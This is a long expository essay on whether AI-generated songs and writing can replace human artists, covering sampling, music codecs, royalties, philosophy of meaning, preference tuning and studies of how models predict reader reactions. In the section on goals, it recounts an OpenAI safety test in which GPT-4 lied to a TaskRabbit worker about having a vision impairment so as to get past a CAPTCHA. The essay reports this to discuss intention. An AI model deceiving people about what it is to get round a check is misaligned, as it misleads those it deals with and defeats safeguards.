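# Can AI-Generated Songs and Writing Replace Human Artists?

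## What AI song and text generators make, and what replacing an artist means

AI song and text generators are programs that turn a short written request into lyrics, a story, a poem or a finished recording with vocals. The text programs are language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. The most prominent music services are Suno and Udio. Stewart (2026) writes in *How AI Music Works* that both can produce broadcast-quality tracks, including vocals, in under a minute. Whether such work can replace human artists depends partly on what these programs do and partly on what "replace" means. Two people who agree on what the programs do can still give opposite answers if one is thinking of background music in supermarkets and the other of Taylor Swift.

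### How a language model writes a verse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines the model as a system that takes the text so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To generate writing, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

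Suppose someone has asked for a verse about a breakup, and the text so far ends with "You left your coat on the". A real model spreads its probabilities over its whole vocabulary, but in this invented example only four words have a chance: "chair" at 50%, "floor" at 30%, "train" at 15% and "moon" at 5%. In their chapter *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers avoid always picking the most likely word because the text comes out generic and often repetitive, and the same request always yields the same verse. Picking words at random according to their probabilities can make the verse strange, because a real vocabulary has so many unlikely words that the model often picks one of them.

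The usual remedy is a setting called temperature, written τ. The model first produces a raw score $u_i$ for each word $i$, and the software divides the scores by τ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gap between likely and unlikely words, and a temperature above 1 narrows it. For the coat:

| Next word | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
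|---|---|---|---|
| chair | 68% | 50% | 38% |
| floor | 25% | 30% | 29% |
| train | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| moon | 1% | 5% | 12% |

At the low setting the moon has all but gone. At the high one, roughly one verse in eight would leave the coat there.

If the model draws the word "chair", everything it writes afterwards depends on that word. By the end of the next line, "air" and "there" will have become more probable, because so many of the songs and poems in the training text rhyme. A user who dislikes the result can ask for a second draft, which the model also generates token by token. The user's request is the beginning of the text that the model continues, so asking for a 1970s country verse makes the words of 1970s country songs more probable. Developers also train the model further, first to follow instructions and then, in a step called preference tuning, to favour the answers that human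 raters preferred.

*'Blank Space'*, a University of Melbourne article about Taylor Swift's fans (Lowe-Brown, Jaswant and colleagues, 2024), quotes a fan with a common complaint. The fan thinks no AI could produce Swift's stranger lines because it "relies on guessing what a likely lyric would be". This is a good objection to a program that always picks the most likely word. It is weaker against one that samples, drawing each word at random according to the network's probabilities. It is weaker still because "likely" means likely given all the preceding text, so a request for an odd image makes odd images likely. But the random draw does not separate good odd words from bad ones, so any such judgement must already be in the probabilities. The phrase "one token at a time" describes only how the words come out, not what the network works out before each one.

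### How a music service makes a recording

Sound is much harder to predict than text because a recording contains tens of thousands of numbers per second. In *Neural audio codecs*, Volhejn (2025) tried the naive approach of training a small language model on a thousand hours of audiobooks to predict those numbers one by one. The model could use only the previous 2,048 numbers, about an eighth of a second of sound, which is shorter than a word. It produced babble, and ten-second samples took half an hour to generate.

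The neural audio codec made the problem manageable. It is a pair of networks, one that compresses sound into tokens and one that turns tokens back into sound. With a codec, a model can predict the next token of music much as a language model predicts the next word. The other main method is diffusion, in which the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step until the result matches the request. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025), a research paper on music generation, divides the field into these two families, and Stewart says most commercial services use some combination of them.

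*StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such combination in full. The user supplies lyrics and a description of the music. The model can then write a plan in ABC notation, which represents a tune with ordinary letters, to set the key, tempo, chords and melody. Next it predicts 50 music tokens for each second of the song, choosing each from a list of 65,536. A separate diffusion network turns the tokens into sound at 48,000 samples a second. For the longest song the system can make, which is five and a half minutes, the model predicts 16,500 tokens and the diffusion network turns them into almost 16 million samples.

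The tokens encode how the song goes, and the renderer fills in how it sounds. Feng and colleagues made the renderer up to nine times larger and got no consistent improvement. They think this is because a renderer cannot recover what the tokens leave out. They also leave open how closely the finished audio follows the written plan.

Suno has not published its design, but its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, outlined it in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*. Given a request for an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip, language models write the lyrics, other software expands "'90s hip-hop" into a fuller description of the style, and the music model turns both into sound. Suno did not teach that model music theory because, Shulman reasoned, a model told about twelve tones would only ever produce twelve. He also says Suno chose next-token prediction over diffusion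 because it cared more about a whole song that tells a story than about crisp audio, and he admits that for a long time anyone could hear the lower audio quality within a second. Country and pop come out best, and he thinks this may be because they are more formulaic.

Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), by contrast, lists diffusion as the method and recordings with written captions as the training material. So two leading products use different methods, and an argument against "next-word prediction" applies more directly to an AI song's lyrics than to its sound.

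### Fully AI-generated and AI-assisted work

*The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a paper on Spotify and cultural labour, defines AI-generated music as songs that AI systems create "without direct human authorship". It distinguishes this music from AI-assisted tools, which leave a person making decisions at the creative stage. TONO (2026), the Norwegian society that collects royalties for composers, uses "AI-assisted" only for music in which AI was a tool in a human creative process. A song is fully AI-generated, then, if a model made it from a prompt with no human performance or composition, and AI-assisted if a person made it and used AI for part of the work, such as drafting lyrics or mixing.

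Many songs are hard to classify as either AI-generated or AI-assisted. Shulman's favourite example is Xania Monet, the stage name of a poet who used Suno to make songs out of poems she had written over a decade. The songs count as AI-assisted because she wrote the words, but they might still take work from session singers.

New products make it harder to draw a line between AI and human music. Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026) announced models that can start from a voice memo, a picture or a video, and can change a single word of a finished song without altering the rest. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, judged several of the new functions to be tools for people who already make music. Someone could hum a tune, have the model build a song on it and then rewrite the lyrics line by line, and no listener could tell who did what.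 Shulman, who sells the tool, thinks it is a mistake to divide music into all AI and no AI, and expects the vast majority of it to contain some. He is right that mixed work exists, and it complicates the question of replacement, because a songwriter who uses AI for the drums and the mixing keeps her audience while her drummer and her engineer lose a job.

### Four questions inside "replace"

People use the word "replace" for four different questions: whether audiences can tell AI work from human work, whether they like it as much, whether they still choose it when they know where it came from, and whether human artists lose income or stop producing because of it. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to another.

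*Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (Lerch, Arthur and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers trying to measure the aesthetic quality of generated music mostly measure only how much a listener likes it or finds it interesting. These ratings don't measure originality, and an inexperienced listener may mistake a clean recording for a good piece.

YourNeuroTune, a Dutch start-up, sells background music made with Suno to cafés, gyms, hotels and shops. The company describes its product as "functional, not for the charts", which Brouwers (2026) uses as his title. Most customers will never wonder who made the music, but some do. In *fAIr trade*, a musician who writes as aparksmusic describes hearing AI jazz in a coffee shop that took great care over its beans. He recognised it by flaws in the reverb and solos that went nowhere. One of the staff confirmed it and mentioned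 the licence fees for playing music in a commercial space. He disliked the music but heard it anyway, because customers don't choose what a café plays.

Human composers can still lose income. The Brussels Times' *Musicians miss out as Belgian retailers turn to AI-generated music in stores* reports that retailers including the supermarket chain Carrefour and the hardware chain Brico have begun to switch. Research commissioned by Sabam, the Belgian copyright society, suggests that Belgian songwriters could lose 25–28% of their earnings from public music use if rights-free AI music became standard. This is a projection, Sabam has an interest in the result, and nobody has yet measured a loss of that size.

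The shops' savings may also be temporary. TONO argues that cafés and gyms still owe the licence fee for AI music if the model learned from protected songs. In November 2026 BumaStemra, the Dutch society for composers and lyricists, threatened to sue YourNeuroTune, but Boles (2026), in *BumaStemra threatens YourNeuroTune over Suno-made AI background music*, found that the society had not yet done so. If the societies win, cafés will lose their main reason for preferring AI tracks, and whether AI replaces composers would depend far more on copyright law than on the music.

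Lowe-Brown and colleagues describe how Taylor Swift's fans hear her songs as an account of her life and find their own lives in it. If a model made an album in her style that fans could not tell from the real thing, and liked just as well when they did not know its origin, many of them might still ignore it once they knew. Swift's income would barely change. Lowe-Brown and colleagues quote an American teenager from a newspaper survey who found it weird to think of a robot singing about "a breakup we all know never happened". Shulman himself told Sequoia Capital that people like a piece of music for its sound and for "the messenger who delivers it".

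But the singer and the writer can be different people. Lowe-Brown and colleagues suspect that if Swift herself sang lyrics from ChatGPT, her fans might still feel the connection. If they are right, AI could replace her co-writers but not her. They offer no data for this guess, and their low opinion of AI lyrics dates from early 2024, so it is a poor guide to current models.

### Two arguments against replacement

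One argument is that a language model cannot aim at an effect as a songwriter does, because it selects words by their probability and does not understand what they will do to a listener. *What defines music as human?*, a 2026 column in the student newspaper the Daily Trojan, gives an everyday version of this argument: "prediction does not imply understanding".

The other argument is that listeners value a song partly for the human effort and experience behind it, which a program lacks. The songwriter Nick Cave, whom Lowe-Brown and colleagues quote, wrote of ChatGPT that "it has endured nothing".

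These arguments lead to different predictions. If the models are limited by their lack of understanding, listeners should notice that their songs are worse without being told that AI made them. If a song's value depends on the person behind it, an AI song could be flawless and still lose value once people learned its origin. Neither argument offers much protection to the composer of café music, whose customer only wanted something cheap and inoffensive.

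## The argument that a language model cannot intend an effect on an audience

The student columnist who wrote that prediction does not imply understanding was compressing an argument that philosophers have worked on since the 1950s. For song lyrics it runs like this:

1. Someone who means something by a line intends the line to have an effect on an audience.
2. Nobody can intend such an effect without beliefs about that audience.
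3. A program that predicts text has no intentions toward an audience and no beliefs about one.
4. So its lyrics mean nothing by themselves. If they move a listener, they do so by luck, or by imitating people who did mean something.

Paul Grice, a British philosopher, supplied the first two steps long before anyone could apply them to software. Linguists and philosophers added the third once language models began to write fluently. The clause about luck and imitation matters most to working artists but is the least well argued.

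### What it takes to mean something by a line

*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) begins with two uses of the word "mean". If spots mean measles, the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, but the conductor can ring by mistake when it isn't, because the bell's meaning depends on a person who means something by it. Grice wanted to know what a person has to do to mean something.

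Intending to produce a belief is not enough to mean something. A murderer might leave another man's handkerchief at the scene so that the detective suspects its owner, but he has not told the detective anything, and his trick works only if the detective fails to see it. So the speaker must also want the audience to recognise his intention. Grice then compared two ways of informing a husband about his wife and another man. A photograph of the couple would make the husband suspicious even if he found it by accident, but a drawing of the same scene would persuade him only if he thought the person who drew it was trying to tell him something. Grice concluded that a person means something by an utterance if he intends it to affect an audience through their recognition of that intention.

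The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* splits this into three conditions, which are easy to try out on a lyric. Take the line from the invented verse in the previous section, "You left your coat on the chair", and suppose that a human songwriter wrote it. She wants listeners to understand that the singer's lover has gone and that the singer can't bring herself to move the coat. On Grice's account she means this if she intends:

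- that the line will lead listeners to believe it of the singer,
- that they will recognise that she wants them to, and
- that recognising this will be part of their reason for believing it.

The argument depends mostly on the last condition. A coat on a chair is poor evidence of a break-up, since people leave coats on chairs every day. Listeners infer the break-up from the coat because they assume that somebody put it in the song for a reason. The songwriter has to believe that her audience will make this inference. If a model sampled the word "chair" because it had a probability of 50%, the listeners' assumption seems false, although they will probably infer the break-up anyway.

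Grice's theory covers less of songwriting than the argument needs. He excluded effects that the audience can't help. If a man blushed whenever he heard a special grunt and recognised the intention behind it, Grice would not say that the grunt meant anything, because the recognition would be a cause of the blush and not a reason for it. He also excluded further consequences. If the songwriter wants her listeners to grasp that the lover has gone and to cry at the thought, the tears are not part of what she means. Goosebumps, dancing and a chorus that people can't get out of their heads also fall outside meaning, even when a human wrote the song. When Grice explained the drawing, he contrasted trying to inform the husband with "trying to produce a work of art".

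His first condition also seems too strict for people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of someone writing a diary, someone practising a speech in an empty room, and a station announcer who reads out the departures without caring whether anyone believes him. All three mean something without trying to affect an audience, as does a songwriter who writes a song and puts it in a drawer. Defenders of the argument can make the weaker claim that a writer must intend to express something, but then the argument is no longer about affecting an audience.

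### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The best-known case against language models comes from two linguists. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions that people use them to convey. If $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intentions, then meaning is a set of pairs:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

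Understanding an expression means working out the intention behind it. A model that learns only from text is given expressions without the intentions, and Bender and Koller argue that it cannot learn those intentions from any amount of text.

"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates its argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. It has never seen the islands and could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects.

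The lonely octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because chat about the day only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what ropes or coconuts are. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A wrote about ropes and nails. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say that she alone has given the reply its meaning. Finally, when a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon, the octopus has nothing useful to say.

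The story contains a claim about meaning and a prediction about behaviour, and the prediction now looks wrong. When Bender and Koller typed the plea about the bear into GPT-2, a model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who limited their claim to systems trained only to predict text and allowed that other kinds of training data might teach a model some meaning. Today's chatbots have also learned from people's ratings of their answers, and many of them from pictures. But if this extra training is why their success doesn't refute the argument, then the argument doesn't apply to them either.

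Lyrics are much closer to the octopus's small talk with A than to the advice A needs when the bear attacks, because listeners don't have to use a break-up song as practical instructions. Bender and Koller accept that the octopus could keep A company with text that was merely coherent, and a good deal of pop music does little more than keep its listeners company in the same way.

### The case that model outputs are meaningless

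Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a newer argument that does not depend on whether the model has had contact with the things its words refer to. They start from ambiguity. Their character Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck in the window. Everyone else can see what it is. Most people would judge that Sita said something false, although her words would be true as the bystanders read them. Her intention must therefore help to fix what "bat" means on this occasion. Or suppose that Sita calls Malik, who is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, "quite tall". She is right if she means tall for his age and wrong if she means tall for a human being.

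Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue more generally that any string of sounds or letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and that only the speaker's attitudes settle which one is in use. They don't think speakers consciously run through these attitudes. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her intention is a matter of which concept led her to speak.

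Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer several reasons for thinking that a language model has no intentions of this kind. The software that splits text into tokens goes by frequency and ignores meaning, so it gives "bat" the same code in both senses. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing inside it marks its tokens as words. Its training rewards only the prediction of the next token, and it picks its words partly at random. When people find sense in the result, they say, readers are supplying "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote it, as someone might with an ant's trail in the sand that happened to spell out a sentence.

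The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because the two senses share a code only when they enter the network. The network then adjusts its representation of each word to fit the words around it, so it represents a bat that flies out of a cave differently from a bat that a cricketer swings. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, describes how earlier systems gave "bank" one fixed representation for rivers and for finance, a flaw that the design of current models avoids. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that the adjusted representation is still just a list of numbers and needs something to connect it with bats. That may be right, but it is the same problem that Bender and Koller raise, and it doesn't depend on ambiguity.

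The point about randomness fails for songwriters. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine Sita telling someone how to get to New York University. She may choose among many wordings, but they all express the same belief about the subway, whereas a model chooses among words with different meanings. That contrast holds for a person giving directions, but a lyricist stuck at "You left your coat on the" might consider "chair", "floor", "train" and "moon", just as the model does, and take whichever rhymes. The coat is invented, so she has no prior belief about where it is.

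### Meaning that comes from the language

Grindrod, a philosopher at the University of Reading, disputes the assumption that every meaningful use of a word needs a new intention. Following the philosopher Emma Borg, he suggests that Grice may be right about how conventions begin. Somebody first uses a sign with a certain intention, and others pick up the habit. It doesn't follow that later users must repeat the intention. Grindrod supports this with two theories of language that were not designed with computers in mind.

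The first comes from Gareth Evans, who distinguished producers from consumers of a name. Producers know the thing itself and can add to what the community associates with its name, while consumers rely on what others have passed down. Everyone now alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod proposes that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. The model depends entirely on people who have dealt with the world, but a consumer still uses the name in the full sense.

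Ruth Millikan's theory requires even less of the speaker. She argues that people keep copying a word because it is useful to speakers and hearers, and that each copy gets its meaning from that history. The ant's trail resembles English only by coincidence, so it has no meaning. But a model writes "coat" in large part because of how people have used the word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word's meaning takes an intention to borrow it. They cite Saul Kripke's example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark. The name reached him through the right history, yet he isn't talking about the emperor. They also imagine a community whose language has exactly the sentences of English but with very different meanings. That community's writing would have the same statistics as ours, so a model trained on it would produce the same sentences.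 They conclude that the model responds to statistics and not to meaning. A defender of conventions can accept both examples. The same sentence would mean different things in the two communities, just as a raised thumb does in different countries, and the difference would lie in the communities, which is where Grindrod already locates meaning.

Grindrod has the stronger argument on this point. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, consider it hardly controversial that model outputs have meaning in the conventional sense. "You left your coat on the chair" is an English sentence about a coat, regardless of who or what produced it.

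Grindrod admits that the account leaves some problems unresolved. Evans thought that using a name required an intention to join in the practice, and Grindrod drops that requirement. Words such as "that" and "she" are harder to explain, because they often get their reference from a speaker's intention or a gesture, and models have little access to either. The same problem arises with "you" in a break-up song, where a human songwriter may have a particular man in mind but a model has nobody. This would be a serious fault in a train announcement, but it hardly matters in a chorus because listeners take "you" to mean their own ex, as Taylor Swift's fans do even when they know whom she had in mind.

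But conventions give the sentence only its literal meaning, which is about a coat and a chair. The break-up is implied, and a listener works it out by asking why somebody mentioned the coat. Grindrod deliberately leaves implied meaning out of his case, so his reply doesn't cover the break-up, which is what makes the line a lyric.

### Goals that come from the prompt

Whether a model can have anything like a reason for mentioning the coat depends on whether it has intentions at all. Millière and Buckner mostly accept that it does not. A person's communicative intentions are fairly stable, fit with her beliefs and often serve larger ones, as when a lecturer raises an objection to utilitarianism to teach her students ethics. By contrast, a model asked to respond as a bird scientist gives accurate facts about birds, but the same model may say that birds are robots if asked to respond as a conspiracy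 theorist.

They do allow "a limited sense" in which a model has something similar, and their example comes from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4. The model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and could hire freelancers through TaskRabbit. When a worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot, the model wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then told him that it had a vision impairment.

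This fits Grice's definition surprisingly well. The lie hid its motive but not the attempt to make the worker believe in the impairment, and he could believe in it only by taking the message as somebody telling him so. Grice also held that an explicit plan is strong but not conclusive evidence of what a speaker intends. Millière and Buckner are rightly cautious, because the goal came from the humans who ran the test and the episode is one anecdote about a system that outsiders could not examine. But their claim that models lack the capacity for long-term planning is out of date, since models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

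A user might ask a model for a verse that makes an ex-boyfriend feel guilty without accusing him of anything. The model might plan to mention something he left behind and avoid the word "sorry", then write to that plan. The goal comes from the user and may disappear when the session ends. A lyricist for hire also gets her goals from clients, and can write a funeral ballad one day and a beer commercial the next. Unlike the model, she brings a life and convictions to the job, but it isn't obvious that she needs them to intend an effect on the mourners.

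The claim that a text predictor has no intentions or beliefs about an audience is too strong, because a goal about how a listener should respond can shape the verse a model writes. Whether the model also has anything we should call a belief about that listener is partly an empirical question, and experiments in predicting people's responses help answer it more than definitions do.

### The person who prompts and selects

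Perhaps a person supplies the intention behind a model's output. Grice made a similar point about traffic lights. A red light means that cars must stop, though it would be odd to say that anybody, even the authority that runs the lights, meant this by that particular change to red. Still, he thought, the light's meaning involves "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a small concession to this view when they say that what a model means by "tall" is indeterminate unless the output is drawing on something in the user's prompt.

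A woman might ask a model for a verse about the coat her ex left behind, throw away nine drafts and send him the tenth. She intends the verse to make him feel something and wants him to recognize that intention, and the verse will affect him partly because he does. She therefore meets all of Grice's conditions, as do people who spend ten minutes choosing a card that a stranger wrote. The poet behind Xania Monet is an even clearer case, because the lyrics came from the poet's own poems. In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) makes a related point about chatbots in general, arguing that users have to help construct the context in which the model's words make sense, both for the model and for themselves.

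The reply weakens as the person does less. Someone who types "sad country song" and publishes the first result unheard intended sadness and country music, but he didn't intend the coat. A company that generates thousands of café music tracks may intend nothing for any one of them except that it be inoffensive. A prompter's intention covers only what she chooses. For those choices, the model does the job of a hired lyricist, and the intention remains hers, as it would if she were the lyricist's client.

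### Critics who ignore the author's aims

In literary criticism, *The Intentional Fallacy* (Wimsatt and Beardsley, 1946) argued that the author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging whether a work succeeds. Poetry Foundation's *On the Intentional Fallacy* (2008) quotes their remark that a poem is "detached from the author at birth" and belongs to the public. The 2008 essay, written by a poet, also borrows an example from the poet Jack Spicer, that you might set out to write about the Vietnam War and finish with a poem about skating in Vermont. If good poems often depart from their authors' plans, then having a plan can't be what makes them good.

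The French critic Roland Barthes went further, describing literature in *Death of the Author* as a voice to which nobody can assign a specific origin. In a longer extract, New Learning Online's *Roland Barthes on the Death of the Author*, he calls a text "made of multiple writings, drawn from many cultures" and finds its unity "not in its origin but in its destination", meaning the reader. This is an extreme description of how people write, but a fairly good one of a language model, which produces text from patterns in millions of other texts and leaves the reader to give it unity.

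Anyone who accepts either view has no reason to rank a model's poem below an identical poem by a human. But both views are about how critics ought to read. Wimsatt and Beardsley could refuse to judge a poem by the poet's plan and still assume that it had a poet. Barthes says that his reader has no history, biography or psychology. A Swift fan is nearly the opposite, since she brings her own break-up to the song and wants to know about Swift's. Nick Cave, who objects that ChatGPT has endured nothing, would not read like Barthes's reader either.

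### Intention, effect and prediction

Even if all these replies fail, and a model's verse has no meaning beyond what readers pretend it has, the verse can still affect an audience. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from such output. If a meaningless sentence can teach someone that bats are mammals, a meaningless verse can make someone cry. The listener has to take the words as English and connect them with her own life, but nobody has to intend the effect, just as nobody intends rain to make people sad.

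Grice rejected the theory that a sign's meaning is roughly its learned tendency to produce some attitude in an audience, because something can have that tendency without having the meaning. People who see a man put on a tail coat tend to conclude that he is going to a dance, but putting on the coat doesn't mean that he is going in the way that a sentence would. This objection is decisive for a philosopher of language, but a record label can settle for a song that tends to produce an attitude in its listeners.

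Selection, like luck and imitation, can produce an effect that nobody intended. Flowers have colours that attract bees because plants with more attractive colours left more offspring. Preference tuning is somewhat similar, since raters' reactions help shape later outputs even though nobody intended any particular line. Grindrod considers this training a marginal addition and thinks it would be odd if it determined whether the outputs had meaning. He may be right, but the training can change how listeners respond without adding any meaning. A rater's approval is only a crude measure of how a crowd responds to a chorus, so a model tuned on it may learn little more than to be agreeable.

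Predicting an effect on an audience is different from having one or intending one. A weather model can forecast rain without wanting it to rain. Similarly, a program that means nothing by its words might still estimate, line by line, which version of a verse would get an audience's attention, something a songwriter may misjudge even when sincere.

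## What language models represent and predict about an audience

Researchers can test how well a language model predicts people's reactions to a text by comparing its predictions with the actual reactions. They have done this with survey messages, short stories and literary fiction. They have studied songs less, so conclusions about lyrics rest largely on results for other kinds of writing.

### Where a model's information about listeners comes from

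Most of what a language model represents about an audience comes from its training text. People wrote nearly all of that text for readers, and a good deal of it records how audiences responded, including album reviews, arguments on fan forums and comments under lyrics. A model that learns to predict the comments under a song must learn something about why one line prompts strangers to write about their divorces and another gets no comments. The record is skewed because people who dance or cry to a song seldom write about it.

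A user can also describe the audience in the prompt, for instance by asking for a chorus "for people who are still angry six months later". The prompt gives the model no other facts about those people, so the description mostly selects among associations the model already had.

Releasing songs provides more information about the audience. Someone who uploads fifty AI songs can see which ones people play to the end and generate more like those. The uploader doesn't need to know why a song worked, and the model doesn't need to represent the reason. But play counts are hard to interpret, because a song may get its plays from a lucky place on a playlist.

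### Two choruses and a reward model

Preference tuning puts people's reactions into the training itself. Developers show raters two answers to the same request and record which one each rater prefers. In the standard version they then train a second network, the reward model, to give every text a score $r$. They fit the scores so that the gap between two texts predicts how often raters will choose one over the other:

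$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used it in *LitBench* to train models to judge short stories.

Suppose raters choose between two choruses for the song about the coat. Chorus A describes what the singer does with the coat ("I hang it up each morning so it won't look like you've gone"), while chorus B states the singer's feelings directly ("I'm broken, so broken, without you"). If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the gap is 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the model predicts that 69% of raters will choose A. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same prediction, so the model can rank the two choruses without measuring whether either is good.

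When a rater chooses between the two, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to her choice, or 0.37 if she picks A and 1.17 if she picks B. A vote for B also moves the scores more than twice as far, because the size of the correction is the probability that the reward model gave to the answer she rejected (0.69 for A, 0.31 for B). After many thousands of such choices, developers train the language model to write texts that the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, but they often start from the same formula.

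The formula discards how strongly individual listeners feel, which a songwriter might care about. A 69% preference for A could mean that every listener leans slightly towards A, or that 69% of listeners always choose A while the other 31% love B and would pay to hear it live. The scores are the same in both cases. Artists with small, devoted followings make their living from listeners like that 31%, and this tuning doesn't reward a model for writing for them unless a user asks.

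### Planning a rhyme

A chorus usually builds towards its last word, and people often doubt that next-word prediction can aim that far ahead. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shared this doubt. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they say they expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, by building an approximate copy of it from 30 million "features", internal units that often correspond to a recognisable concept or word. When they asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line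 break, before the model had written any of that line.

To check that these features mattered, the researchers changed them inside the original model:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit".
- When they put in the feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.
- When they suppressed the feature for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended in "jaguar", according to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*.

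Within the couplet, the changes worked only at the line break. They also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. The model tended to write a comparison ("like a") when "rabbit" was active, and built the sentence differently when it wasn't. Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

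That was one model, and outsiders could not inspect its internals. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler method on 23 models that anyone can download. They measured a model's average internal activity at the end of first lines with one rhyme sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single point. Before this change, Google's Gemma 2 followed a first line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the researchers pushed it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

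Maar and colleagues also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. All 23 models produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with, so the middle of the second line must have been leading to that rhyme. The effect was weaker in small models but appeared even in those with only a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns.

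These experiments show that a next-word predictor can write towards a goal, but not that it always does. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some, and they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The experiments also provide little evidence that models represent listeners. A rhyme is a relation between two words, so a model can plan to end a line with "rabbit" without representing anyone who will hear it. In one poem about a bot named Claude, injecting "rabbit" into the model led it to write "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". The line is grammatical and ends with the intended word, but most songwriters would cross it out. Planning can help a writer achieve an effect, but a person or a model still has to predict what effect the words will have.

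### Forecasting the results of experiments

Many survey experiments have measured how people react to words. Researchers show different versions of a message to different people and measure how much their answers differ. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 such experiments from the United States, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary respondents and each version of the message, asked how those people would answer, and compared the simulated answers across versions.

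GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. This held for experiments that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended, so it can't have just been reproducing results from that data. But the predicted effects were too large, around twice the real ones according to a commentary on the study by Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. He also notes that combined human and model forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

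GPT-4 may have exaggerated partly because it is an older model. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave newer models the public plans of economic trials and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much people differ on an outcome), compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect of the other papers. When Astra's forecasts for two effects differed by 1 unit, the real effects differed by 0.86 on average, so it still exaggerated slightly.

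The survey experiments are closer to songwriting than the economic trials are, because a songwriter choosing between two drafts of a line faces the same kind of problem as a researcher choosing between two versions of a message. If GPT-4 could already rank the messages about as well as a panel of people, then learning to predict text probably teaches a model something about how words affect readers. It is less certain whether the model can predict sadness or delight as well, since survey experiments mostly measure opinions.

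### Following a reader's feelings through a passage

In *LitArc-Bench*, Su, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured readers' feelings directly. They divided each of 39 literary excerpts in Chinese, most of them translations, into seven pieces. At a university in Beijing, 81 adults read the pieces in order and, immediately after each one, rated their feelings on three scales from 1 to 9: how pleasant they felt (valence), how stirred up (arousal) and how much in control (dominance). Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, then rated the same pieces in the same order without seeing what came next.

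A model could do well at this without reading the text, because excerpts tend to build up towards the end. A forecast that used only the position of each piece correlated at 0.47 with readers' arousal. Su and colleagues therefore looked at the places where readers' feelings moved by at least half a point against the usual trend. The models got the direction right in 69–76% of these cases for valence and 53–68% for arousal and dominance, where guessing would give 50%. The models' ratings of an excerpt also fitted readers' responses to that excerpt better than responses to the other 38.

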